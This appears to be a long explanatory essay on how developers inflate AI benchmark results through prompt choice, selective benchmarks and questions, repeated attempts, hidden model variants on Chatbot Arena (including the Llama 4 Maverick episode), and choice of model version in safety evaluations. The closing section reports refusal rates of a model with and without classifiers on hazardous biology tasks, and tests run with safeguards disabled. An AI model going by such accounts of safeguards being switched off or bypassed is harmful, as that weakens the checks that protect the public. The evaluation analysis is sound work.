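A developer with only one model can still pick from several results. The score depends on the wording of the questions, which questions count, how many attempts the model gets, and which users and products the test imitates. If the developer tries several options and publishes the best score, it gains as the best-of-N formula describes, even though the model never changes.

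### How the question is worded

Evaluators normally put each benchmark question in a template, a fixed text that explains the task and the answer format. The benchmark's creators usually supply one, but a developer testing its own model can write another.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, tested prompt changes that few human readers would notice. They kept the words the same but varied the capital letters, the punctuation after a label such as "Passage", and the numbering of the options. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 tasks with several language models. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points, and in one case a change of format raised the score of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B by 76 points. A format that suited one model often did not suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B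 or a larger LLaMA-2 model led the other by at least two points in one format, there was a 14 per cent chance that it would trail by at least two points in a different one.

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) also changed the wording of the instructions. They collected roughly 200 paraphrases for each of 25 tasks and used paraphrases from earlier work for 14 more. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one model's performance by 28 per cent on average and raised that of a larger model from the same family by 46 per cent. On one task, a model came first out of 11 with one paraphrase and ninth with another. Those were the two paraphrases whose rankings differed most, and each score came from only 100 questions, so luck probably explains part of the change in rank. Still, the differences between instructions were statistically significant on 21 of the 25 tasks.

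Developers often did not disclose which template they had used, and Mizrahi and colleagues note this omission in the reports on LLaMA, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. They accept that a developer may have a good reason to withhold a template, since a published one can leak into the training data of later models. But outsiders cannot rerun the test without the template, and even if it is published, they cannot tell from it how many others the developer tried first.

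### Sensitive models or rigid marking

Much of this variation may have come from the marking. Many older tests accepted only an exact form of words, or ignored what the model wrote and compared the probabilities it gave to the listed options. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks using 12 prompt templates. Where they could, they marked the results both the old way and with a second language model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On a set of school science questions, Google's Gemma 2 scored from 25 to 90 per cent under the old marking, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points under the old marking and half a point under the new. Sclar and colleagues mostly compared option probabilities, so their largest gaps probably reflect the scoring method as much as the models.

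The new marking only partly solved the problem. People who checked a sample of the answers found that the model was right with some templates and wrong with others on 27 per cent of questions, though these changes mostly cancelled out in the total score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the share of questions with such changes was 48 per cent, and the rankings of four open models under different templates had an average correlation of only 0.50.

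Some developers now publish how much scores vary with the prompt. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia tested its model of that name with prompts that differed in wording, level of detail, answer format and the position of the question. It averaged eight runs of each prompt, and these averages had a standard deviation across prompts of 0.4 to 0.8 points on four benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B varied more, with a standard deviation of up to 1.9 points. If the prompts' scores behave like independent draws from a normal distribution, picking the best of ten prompts would add about 1.3 points for Nvidia's model and 2.9 points for OpenAI's, at the largest standard deviation for each. That is far less than the early studies suggested, but enough to take first place on a leaderboard such as SWE-bench Verified, where new records often beat the old ones by less than a point.

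Prompts matter more when the test imitates careless typing. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. The table shows how many points three of the models tested lost under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Stray characters at either end | Added context | Paraphrase |
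|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Romanou and colleagues found that a single change of this kind altered the ranking of the models in 63 per cent of cases, but they ran each test only once, so some of the variation is random. Both commercial models date from 2025, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which probably made it look more fragile than it is in ordinary use.

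Their figures also allow an estimate of how much a developer could gain by searching for a flattering prompt. The most favourable stray characters raised Claude's average score by about 1.5 points and GPT-5's by 0.8, while the best paraphrase barely raised either score. The standard prompt was already close to the best one. So for a reader who wants to know how a strong model will do with people who type badly, using the benchmark's own clean text inflates the score more than any choice of prompt would. Every developer that uses the standard text gets this advantage, though its size varies.

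### Which benchmarks and questions count

The people who write a paper or a product announcement normally decide which benchmarks go into it. Readers usually can't see which other benchmarks the writers ran and left out.

Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much the choice of datasets can change which method looks best. Time series forecasting predicts future values of a quantity, such as electricity use, from past ones. Papers that propose a new method typically test it on three to six datasets. Roque and colleagues ran 13 methods on 13 datasets, then checked what an author could have claimed by reporting only some of the results. There are 715 ways to choose four datasets out of 13, and depending on the choice, any of six methods could have come first and any of ten could have been in the top three. Using six datasets instead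 of three lowered the risk of naming the wrong method as the best by about 40 per cent.

This experiment shows what selection could do, but it is not evidence that any particular author chose datasets to favour a method. Roque and colleagues use "cherry-picking" even for a random choice of a few unrepresentative datasets. An honest author who tests on four datasets may also name the wrong winner, but won't systematically favour one method.

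Stating the criteria for a choice helps only if they determine what is chosen. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (2026), another forecasting study, lists its criteria for selecting 30 datasets: public availability, a range of subjects, sufficient length and use in earlier benchmarks. These are sensible, but many other sets of 30 would presumably meet them. The study also averages each large collection of series into one, which is a further choice. Once fixed, a rule such as "every dataset in this public archive with at least 500 observations" would leave the author nothing to choose.

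The type of question can matter as much as the subject. *EduArt* (2026) tests knowledge of art history with questions from school and examination materials. Some models scored more than 94 per cent on the multiple-choice questions but below 25 per cent when they had to complete a text in their own words, and below 10 per cent when they had to find errors in a text. A developer could truthfully report the multiple-choice result as a score in art history.

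### When it is fair to leave questions out

Developers have also reported scores on only part of a benchmark. When OpenAI announced GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it left out 23 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because they would not run on its computers. The model solved 54.6 per cent of the other 477. OpenAI disclosed the omission and said the score would be 52.1 per cent if the 23 counted as failures. Two months earlier, Anthropic had left out 11 problems for the same reason in some of its results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and listed the omitted problems by name.

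A problem that will not run provides no information about the model, so leaving it out can be reasonable. The same goes for a question with a wrong answer key or a programming task whose tests reject correct solutions. But a developer can find a respectable objection to almost any question its model got wrong.

A reader can first ask whether someone could have applied the reason for an exclusion without seeing the model's answers. In *The Wording Effect*, for example, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) generated new wordings of benchmark problems and, before showing them to the models they were testing, discarded any that had changed the correct answer. A developer that looks for faults only among its model's failures is using the model's answers to choose what to exclude, even if every fault it finds is real. Suppose a model solves 400 of 500 problems, or 80 per cent, and 100 of the 500 are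 ambiguous, of which it solved 80. Removing all the ambiguous problems leaves 320 solved out of 400, which is still 80 per cent. Removing only the 20 that the model failed leaves 400 out of 480, or 83.3 per cent.

When a developer removes faulty problems from a test, the reader should check whether rival models were scored on the same reduced test. Removing such problems tends to raise every model's score, so a developer that makes this legitimate correction only for its own model gains an advantage.

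If the explanation for leaving out questions is unclear, a reader can still calculate how much the omission could have changed the score. Let *x* be the fraction of questions left out and *s* the score on the rest. The full score must lie between *s*(1 − *x*), if the model would have failed all the missing questions, and *s*(1 − *x*) + *x*, if it would have passed them all. For GPT-4.1 the range is 52.1 to 56.7 per cent. If a model still beats its rival at the bottom of its range, the exclusion doesn't change which model scores higher, whatever the developer's motive. If its lead disappears, the claim depends on the developer's reason for the exclusion, and a reader should want the list of missing questions.

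### How many attempts

Language models usually give somewhat different answers each time, so a developer also has to decide how many attempts to allow. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) describes two ways to score repeated attempts. Under pass@k, a model gets credit for a problem if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, while under pass^k all *k* must succeed.

Suppose a model has a 60 per cent chance of solving any problem and its attempts are independent. With five attempts, it scores 99 per cent under pass@k, which requires at least one success (1 − 0.4⁵), and 8 per cent under pass^k, which requires all five to succeed (0.6⁵). If instead it always solves the same 60 per cent of problems and never the others, it scores 60 per cent under both. Real models fall in between. Readers therefore can't convert one score into another without results for individual problems, or tell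 how many attempts the model made unless the developer says so.

Thakur and colleagues ran a similar test, but varied the wording of problems instead of repeating attempts. They gave eight fairly small models 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, with an average of 20 rewordings per problem. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4 per cent of a set of school arithmetic problems in their original wording. It solved 99.2 per cent in at least one version, but only 38.2 per cent in every version. Thakur and colleagues conclude that single scores overstate how robust the strongest models are.

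The 38 per cent is less alarming than it looks, because it counts only the problems that Phi-4 got right in all 21 versions. If Phi-4 had an independent 95.5 per cent chance of solving each version, it would still get all 21 right on only 38 per cent of problems. Choosing one wording for the whole test would not necessarily produce a score near either 38 or 99 per cent. The result also depends on the language models that wrote, checked and marked the rewordings, and Thakur and colleagues did not compare the models' judgements with people's. When they used other models for these jobs, the average share of problems that a model solved at first but failed in some other wording fell from 46 to as low as 34 per cent.

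How much extra attempts help a user depends on who picks the winner. Pass@k requires someone who already knows the right answer, so a user with a new problem can't rely on it. Anthropic got its highest Claude 3.7 Sonnet score with a method that a user could copy. It had the model write several solutions to each problem, discarded those that broke the software's existing tests, and had a scoring model choose one of the rest. It did not use the hidden tests that determine the benchmark score. On the 489 problems that ran, this method raised the score from 63.7 to 70.3 per cent.

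Pass@k is like naming a tontine nominee after everyone has died, while Anthropic's method is closer to having a doctor examine the children before choosing one. The improvement is real for anyone willing to pay for the additional computing, but comparing the higher score with a rival's single attempt is misleading. The extra attempts affected the score much more than the 11 missing problems did, since counting those problems as failures would have lowered the single-attempt score by only 1.4 points.

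### Which users, languages and products

A developer running its own evaluations usually decides whose questions to imitate, and it knows far more than outsiders about what people ask. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on 250,000 conversations with Claude from a single week. About one in 200 concerned elections or voting, and users asked whom or what to vote for in only about one US conversation in 10,000. Outsiders can see these figures but can't read the conversations, so they can't check whether a set of test questions resembles what users asked.

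Outside testers have to find a substitute. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test that the American nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned before the midterms. The researchers took questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. By late October they had almost 152,000 answers about 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 per cent could have led someone to miss a deadline or make a similar mistake.

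The services gave no usable answer to 32 per cent of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14 per cent for the same questions in English. The same services would therefore have a failure rate of about 16 per cent in a test with one Spanish question in ten, and 23 per cent in a test with equal numbers in each language. The Spanish part covered only four questions in three states, so the gap may be different elsewhere.

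The choice of topic also affected the results. Across all questions, 5.1 per cent of answers contained a clear factual error, so a headline about voting rules gives a worse impression than one about the whole test. The researchers also asked about attacks on Democratic candidates in ten important races, and Gardner mentions no equivalent questions about Republicans. On these questions, the share of citations to reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18 to 4 per cent. The research organisation ISD collected 400 answers about ten states from each of six models. It chose the states partly because they had recently changed their election rules or faced lawsuits over them. That is a good way to find errors, but the error rate will probably be higher than voters across the country would experience.

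An AI system may answer the same question differently depending on who asks. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are studying this for election questions, but they thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy, according to Hsu in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*.

### The dispute over Claude's election answers

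Claude did worst on the voting questions in the nonprofit's test. It gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three, compared with one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. NPR, the American public radio network, reported Anthropic's reply in November 2026 in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, which programmers use to build Claude into their own software, and that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive as a result. The nonprofit replied that it had got similar results through the web interface.

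Testers had known about this difficulty for more than two years. In January 2024, about 50 election officials, researchers and other experts tested five models for the AI Democracy Projects and rated half of the answers inaccurate. PBS reported that four of the five models wrongly said voters in Nevada could not register in the last weeks before an election. The organisers tested the models through developer interfaces, and they acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that these do not always give the same answers as the public websites.

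Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle. Its election safeguards include directing people to accurate voting information, and a test that bypasses them does not measure what a voter using Claude's own app would see. But testing the developer interface is also realistic, because some voters use other companies' products that depend on it. The interface is better suited to testing the underlying model than to testing Anthropic's public chatbot.

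The interface may not explain Claude's poor result. Anthropic said only that safeguards may have been inactive, and if the nonprofit's web results were comparable, inactive safeguards can't account for much of the error rate. The nonprofit gains nothing obvious from Claude specifically doing badly, though an organisation that campaigns about AI and elections may get more attention for a high error rate than for a low one. The two sides could settle most of this by asking both interfaces the same questions on the same day and publishing the two error rates.

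## Choosing the model: private variants on Chatbot Arena and the Llama 4 case

On the website Chatbot Arena, the public writes the questions and votes on the answers, so developers control neither. But developers can privately test several variants there before choosing which to release. In April 2025, researchers criticised this practice, and Meta advertised its new Llama 4 Maverick model with a score that belonged to a different version. The site opened in 2023 and later renamed itself LMArena, then Arena.

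### How votes become a rating

A visitor to Arena types a prompt and receives two answers, labelled Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad" (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The site picks the two models and reveals their names only after the vote.

Arena rates AI models using the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that predicts the result of any pairing from the difference between the two ratings. Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena's software looks for the ratings that best fit all the votes. On Arena's scale, a model rated *d* points above its opponent should win with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), ignoring ties. A 17-point lead means winning 52 per cent of the time, and a 100-point lead means 64 per cent.

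The leading models have similar ratings. When Hays, Li and colleagues checked the leaderboard for *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), the top model was winning 58 per cent of its contests with the model in twentieth place. By the formula, that is a lead of about 56 points, so a gain of 20 points could move a model up several places.

Luck can produce gains of that size. After 1,000 votes between evenly matched models, the share of wins has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Each percentage point corresponds to about seven rating points, so the rating has a standard error of about 11 points. After 3,000 votes, the rating's standard error is about 6 points.

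### Testing before release

A developer can enter an unreleased model under an anonymous label. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site's policy in October 2026, Arena collects at least 1,000 votes, privately tells the developer the result and removes the model. A developer may enter several variants and withdraw any of them. If a model is already public when its test begins, Arena does not stop the test, and it publishes the score whatever it is. So a developer can see several scores and then decide which model the public will hear about only if it tests the models before release.

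In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues investigated how developers used this option. They combined records of about two million battles (Arena's term for its comparisons) from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers. To find the private variants, they collected about 5,800 more battles from the site in early 2025 and recorded the models' answers to questions about their identity.

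They traced 27 private variants to Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, ten to Google, one to the small company Reka and none to any academic laboratory. Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images had another 16 Meta variants, bringing Meta's total to 43. The true numbers may be higher, because the count comes from a sample of battles and leaves out some of Arena's specialised leaderboards.

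Singh and colleagues suspect that the practice began before the period they sampled. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and a different Google model took the lead on the 21st. They think this sequence is unlikely unless Google was testing several variants at once. The timing is suggestive, but Google could also have had two models ready for ordinary reasons.

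The researchers were not neutral. Eight of the 13 work at Cohere, which develops competing models, or at its research arm, Cohere Labs, where Singh and Nan work. The other five work at universities and a non-profit institute. The researchers disclose that some of them had submitted models to Arena, and that they began the study because one of those models seemed to appear in too few battles. Arena disputed several of their findings, but not the count of 27 private variants.

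### Two tests on the live site

Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of other companies' private variants, so they submitted variants of their own. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena they were identical. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release.

| Test | Lower score | Higher score | Gap | Models ranked in between |
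|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | 1052 (+21/−22) | 1069 (+19/−23) | 17 | 4 |
| Different candidates | 1059 (+18/−23) | 1097 (+29/−25) | 38 | 9 |

If the error ranges are 95 per cent intervals, each copy's score has a standard error of about 11 points, and the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 15. Two identical models would then differ by 17 points or more about one time in four. The result is consistent with chance, as LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out. LMArena also complained that the researchers had left out the error ranges, but the researchers' May 2025 text includes them.

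Chance alone put four other models between the two equally good copies on the leaderboard, which is what the test needed to show. A developer that saw both scores and published only the 1069 would have moved past those four models by luck. Arena treats the overlapping error ranges as evidence that its measurements work properly, and they do when nobody has selected the score. But when a developer picks the higher of two scores, the error range around it is too high on average. With errors of this size, the higher score from two identical copies will be on average about 6 points above their true rating.

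The gap between the two candidates is harder to explain by chance, since models of equal quality would differ by 38 points or more only about 3% of the time. But Singh and colleagues describe the scores as "the extreme ends" of those the two models obtained. If they chose the widest gap from several readings, the evidence for a real difference is weaker than the 3% figure suggests.

### How much private testing gains

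A single pair of copies cannot show the average gain, so Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation. Their May 2025 text reports both a gain of about 100 points from ten variants and a gain of about 50 points from twenty. These results are inconsistent, because under the same assumptions, testing more variants cannot lower the average gain. By the best-of-N formula, the 50-point gain requires scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points, less than half of what the 100-point gain requires. The abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* for the NeurIPS conference later that year mentions neither figure, and Singh and colleagues' conference slides show a simulation without stating the size of the gain.

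LMArena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, not one measured on the site. The criticism is fair, and neither number is good evidence of what a developer gains in practice. LMArena estimates the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

That estimate is close to what luck alone should produce. The next table uses the standard errors above to show how far, on average, the highest-scoring of several identical copies would score above its true rating.

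| Votes per copy | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 17 | 22 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 4 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Arena counts only the inflation from luck, while the simulation measures the whole gap between the winning variant and the developer's average variant. If variants differ in quality as much as the two larger Aya models seemed to, those differences can easily add more to the gap than luck does.

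*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses 4,676 Arena matches to calculate that reporting the best of 27 results gains 32 to 56 points, which falls between the two sides' figures. This estimate does not settle the dispute, because most of the variation behind it comes from changing the AI model that judges the answers, while on Arena the judges are people whom a developer cannot choose.

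Similar variants also give a developer less choice than the same number of unrelated ones. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) ask how many hidden variants there could be before a published lead is no longer convincing evidence that the developer had a better model. In their examples, 27 related variants require the same correction as 5 to 19 unrelated ones. They were considering fixed benchmarks, where all variants answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. On Arena, each variant meets different voters and prompts, so the luck in its score is more nearly independent, even if the variants themselves are much alike.

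### The Llama 4 Maverick that people could not download

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said Maverick offered excellent value, "with an experimental chat version" scoring 1417 on Arena. The programmer Simon Willison preserved the wording on his blog. The score put Meta in second place, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that testers then noticed that the ranked version was not the one Meta had released.

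Within days, Arena said Meta should have made clear that the ranked model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the released version to the site and promised to tighten its policy.

Meta replied, in a statement quoted by AI News, that the ranked model was "a chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LM Arena". The company said it often tried out variants and had now released its open version for others to customise. Meta's announcement had used the word "experimental", but a reader who did not know that it referred to a separate model would have taken 1417 as the score of the Maverick that Meta released.

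By 12 April the released version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, below several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The Decoder cautions that the score differences are small, so a fall of thirty places is less dramatic than it sounds.

Part of the experimental version's appeal was its style. When Arena's ratings are adjusted for the length and formatting of answers, the model drops from second place to fifth. It still did far better than the released version, so either Meta's tuning had improved more than the presentation or the adjustment misses some of what voters like.

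Nobody outside Meta and Arena knows how the experimental version compared with Meta's other private variants. Yang and Chen write that Meta tested 27 variants and "released the best", but the version that took second place was not the one people could download. Picking the top scorer among 27 equally good variants would raise the score by about 13 points through luck if each had 3,000 votes, or 22 if each had 1,000. That is probably too little to explain the fall from second place to 32nd. The customisation that Meta acknowledged is a more likely cause.

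The case therefore differs from ordinary best-of-N selection, in which the developer releases the winning variant. New votes on Meta's experimental version would have made its rating more accurate, but users could not get that version. The closest parallel in the tontine records is from 1693, when, Milevsky suspects, living children were substituted for dead ones.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved.

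LeCun's account goes further than the Arena episode because it describes several tests. Suppose one variant scores 80 per cent in programming and 60 per cent in conversation, and another does the reverse. A developer that reports the better result on each test under a single name would advertise 80 per cent for both, although neither variant achieves that. LeCun does not identify the benchmarks or the size of the effect. He was leaving to found a company and, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, had other complaints about Meta's management. Still, the account comes from a senior insider and agrees with what Arena had already established about one of the scores.

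### Arena's case for private testing

Near the end of development, a company usually has several candidate models with different strengths and must choose one. Singh and colleagues accept this. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, and that early feedback from thousands of people helps them do so. If a company releases the candidate that people preferred, its users get a better product than if it had chosen blindly. A rule that forced companies to release whichever variant they tested first would make the leaderboard fairer, but some released models would be worse.

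The argument depends on voters' preferences matching what users need. Voters see two answers and may reward a friendly tone or a neat layout over accuracy. Developers also learn what voters like through private testing, because Arena shares conversations with the companies whose unreleased models it tests. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the experiment does not measure the gain on the live site. The result still suggests that Arena's data can help with questions like Arena's, but Singh and colleagues found little benefit on other tasks.

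Arena's reply on luck is stronger. The site keeps collecting votes after a model's release, which gives the winner a fresh test. How quickly the new votes correct the score depends on whether Arena keeps the old ones. Suppose luck has inflated a rating by 22 points over 1,000 private votes. If Arena adds the new votes to the old, about 7 points of inflation remain after 2,000 new votes and about 2 after 9,000. If it discards the private votes, the inflation disappears at once, though the new score will be less precise at first.

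Arena says the bias shrinks as new votes accumulate, which suggests that it keeps the old votes. But it can exclude old votes, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records the change but gives no reason. With a gradual correction, the score is still most inflated on the day of release, when a developer is most likely to advertise it.

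Arena also denies favouring anyone. It says it published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as the site had room for. Large companies, it says, entered more because they had more models. By its count, Cohere had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues count four Cohere variants, excluding the image leaderboard, and say those four were part of their own experiment.

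Cohere clearly had access by early 2025, but it is less certain whether smaller developers knew about it before then. In its reply, Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone could test multiple variants, so the earlier rules had presumably not made this plain. If only some developers knew about the option, they had an advantage, even if Arena would have granted it to anyone who asked.

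### Five recommendations and what Arena did

Singh and colleagues asked Arena for five changes, some of which concern fairness more generally. They found, for instance, that Google's and OpenAI's models had each appeared in up to 34 per cent of a day's battles, while Reka's highest share was 3.3 per cent. Arena had also, without notice, almost stopped including 205 of the 243 public models in battles, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. The table compares their proposals with Arena's policy in October 2026.

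| Recommendation | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score permanently, including those of private variants | Not adopted. Private results go to the developer, which may withdraw a variant |
| Set a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time | Not adopted. Developers may test several, "subject to our system's constraints" |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Not adopted. Arena gives examples of reasons for retiring a model but sets no shares |
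| Show models in battles according to how uncertain their ratings are | Partly addressed. Public models typically have equal chances, with exceptions, and Arena reweights the votes |
| List all retired models | Adopted |

In May 2025, LMArena (2025) promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. Since September 2025, Arena has marked a released model's score as "preliminary" if it had first tested the model anonymously. The newer rule covers more models, because it applies even after a single private test. But it requires only "enough" new votes, and the mark does not show how many variants the developer tried.

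Other new rules address the Llama 4 problem more directly. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, covers models that appear on the leaderboard shortly before their general release. The developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the released model. The developer must also keep the model available for at least 30 days. Under these rules, Meta could have kept its 2025 ranking only if it had also offered the experimental version to the public.

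The April policy still allowed developers to choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. These instructions can change how a model behaves, so a developer could have had a model ranked with different instructions from those its customers used. By October Arena had deleted the sentence allowing developers to choose a system prompt, but the policy does not explicitly forbid it.

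The rules have become looser in two respects. In May 2025 Arena normally required 3,000 votes before publishing a score, unless the error range was small enough to separate the model from its neighbours. The current minimum is 1,000, although Arena says it typically collects more. A score based on a third as many votes has an error about 1.7 times as large, so a developer who picks the best-scoring variant can benefit more from chance. Arena also promised in 2025 to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard from that July. Its policies of April and October 2026 mention only "a fraction" of the data.

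### Would publishing every score be enough?

If Arena published all the private scores, readers could see how many variants a developer had tried and how the best one compared with the rest, but the developer would still have several chances at a high rank. Hays and colleagues study this situation, in which every model is public and a developer submits extra copies of one of them. They prove that under Arena's ranking method, a copy helps a developer whose model has a reasonable but uncertain chance of coming first. The copy collects its own votes, so it may score higher than the original by luck. It also gives every other model one more opponent, which can help or hurt the developer, but they show that this effect is small.

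They propose having each developer rank its own models. If the votes put two of them in the opposite order, both receive the lower of the two scores. Under this rule, a developer that entered the two Aya copies, and ranked one above the other before seeing any votes, would gain nothing from the extra copy. If its favourite went on to score 1052, both copies would receive 1052. If its favourite went on to score 1069, that copy would keep the score, which it would also have received on its own.

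This makes the developer choose before the result is known, as a tontine subscriber did. It would not by itself stop private testing, because a developer could still try 27 variants anonymously and enter only the best one. The permanent publication that Singh and colleagues demand would have to be in place first.

### Rank as a fixed pool

Arena now gives every model a unique rank, so the places form a fixed pool, like the yearly payment of a tontine. If Cohere had published the copy that happened to score higher, the four models with scores between 1052 and 1069 would each have dropped one place, even though they were no worse than before. Their developers would have had no way to find out why.

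The ratings are also relative. The Bradley–Terry model predicts votes only from differences between ratings, so adding 50 points to every model's rating would change nothing. If every developer gained equally from private testing, the ranks would stay the same, just as no subscriber gained an advantage when everyone picked nominees equally well. Unlike in the tontine, users might be better off, because each company would have released a variant that people liked more. The developers that lose are those that cannot afford to train many variants or did not know they could test them.

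Hays and colleagues assume that developers care about coming first, either overall or in a category such as open-weight models. If they are right, a leaderboard is most like the French tontines of 1733, in which the last survivor of each small group took the group's whole income. Small differences near the top then matter a great deal, and luck can reverse these most easily. On another leaderboard, for fixed benchmarks, Yang and Chen examined 394 leads of one model over the next and found only three statistically significant, before accounting for any hidden variants.

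To show this uncertainty, Arena prints a range of possible ranks beside each model, calculated from the error ranges of the scores. Readers who check the range will give little weight to a lead of a few points. But the calculation does not account for selection, so the range for a newly released winner is too favourable until new votes dilute the old ones.

Like a tontine issuer, Arena loses nothing directly when one participant gains at another's expense. It does have a reputation to protect, and its quick response to Meta shows that it takes this seriously. But it also sells evaluations. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026 this service was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. AI developers are the obvious buyers, and those that test many variants would lose the most from a rule that made every score public.

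## Choosing the model version in safety evaluations

On Chatbot Arena, one developer's flattering score pushes other companies' models down the ranking. A safety evaluation usually tests a single model against a fixed standard, such as whether it could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The developer can often decide which version the testers receive, and one version of a model may refuse every dangerous request while another refuses almost none.

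### What testers can learn from each version

While training a model, a developer saves copies of it, called checkpoints or snapshots. Part of the training teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic then add classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. The release candidate is the version the developer expects to release if nothing goes wrong.

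| Version tested | What testers can learn | What they cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | Whether dangerous abilities are emerging while there is still time to add protections | How the finished model will behave |
| Version without refusal training | What the model could do for someone who got past every safeguard | How hard it is to get past them |
| Release candidate with classifiers off | Whether the model itself refuses | What ordinary users can obtain |
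| Full product | What ordinary users can obtain | What would happen if a safeguard failed |

OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. Three weeks earlier, it had given SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, several configurations of the model, all using the same checkpoint. The next table, from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), shows how often each configuration refused requests in one benchmark of hazardous biology tasks.

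| Configuration | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| No biological safeguards at all | 0% |
| Classifiers off, first variant | 2.1% |
| Classifiers off, updated variant | 100% |
| Full production safeguards | 100% |

OpenAI supplied the updated variant after SecureBio reported the 2.1 per cent. Earlier OpenAI models had refused all these requests even without classifiers, so something had gone wrong with this one. Tests of the full product could not have revealed the fault, because the classifiers blocked every request before and after the repair. SecureBio considers the model's own refusals important because people may get round the classifiers and a developer can switch them off for trusted users.

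The configuration made little difference to scores on a virology test where human experts average 22 per cent. Four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra scored between about 59 and 62 per cent. SecureBio left refused questions out of these scores, so a model that refused nine questions in ten and got 60 per cent of the rest right would score 60 per cent. If refusals counted as wrong answers, it would score 6 per cent. The higher figure is better for judging the model's knowledge, and the lower one for judging how much help a user would get.

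### Two government tests with the safeguards off

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published two reports in December 2026 on model versions that differed from those available to the public. For one of them, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, AISI disabled the cyber safeguards of both models and of the older GPT-5.6 Sol. It warned that the results did not reflect how the models perform in public deployment, where the safeguards are on.

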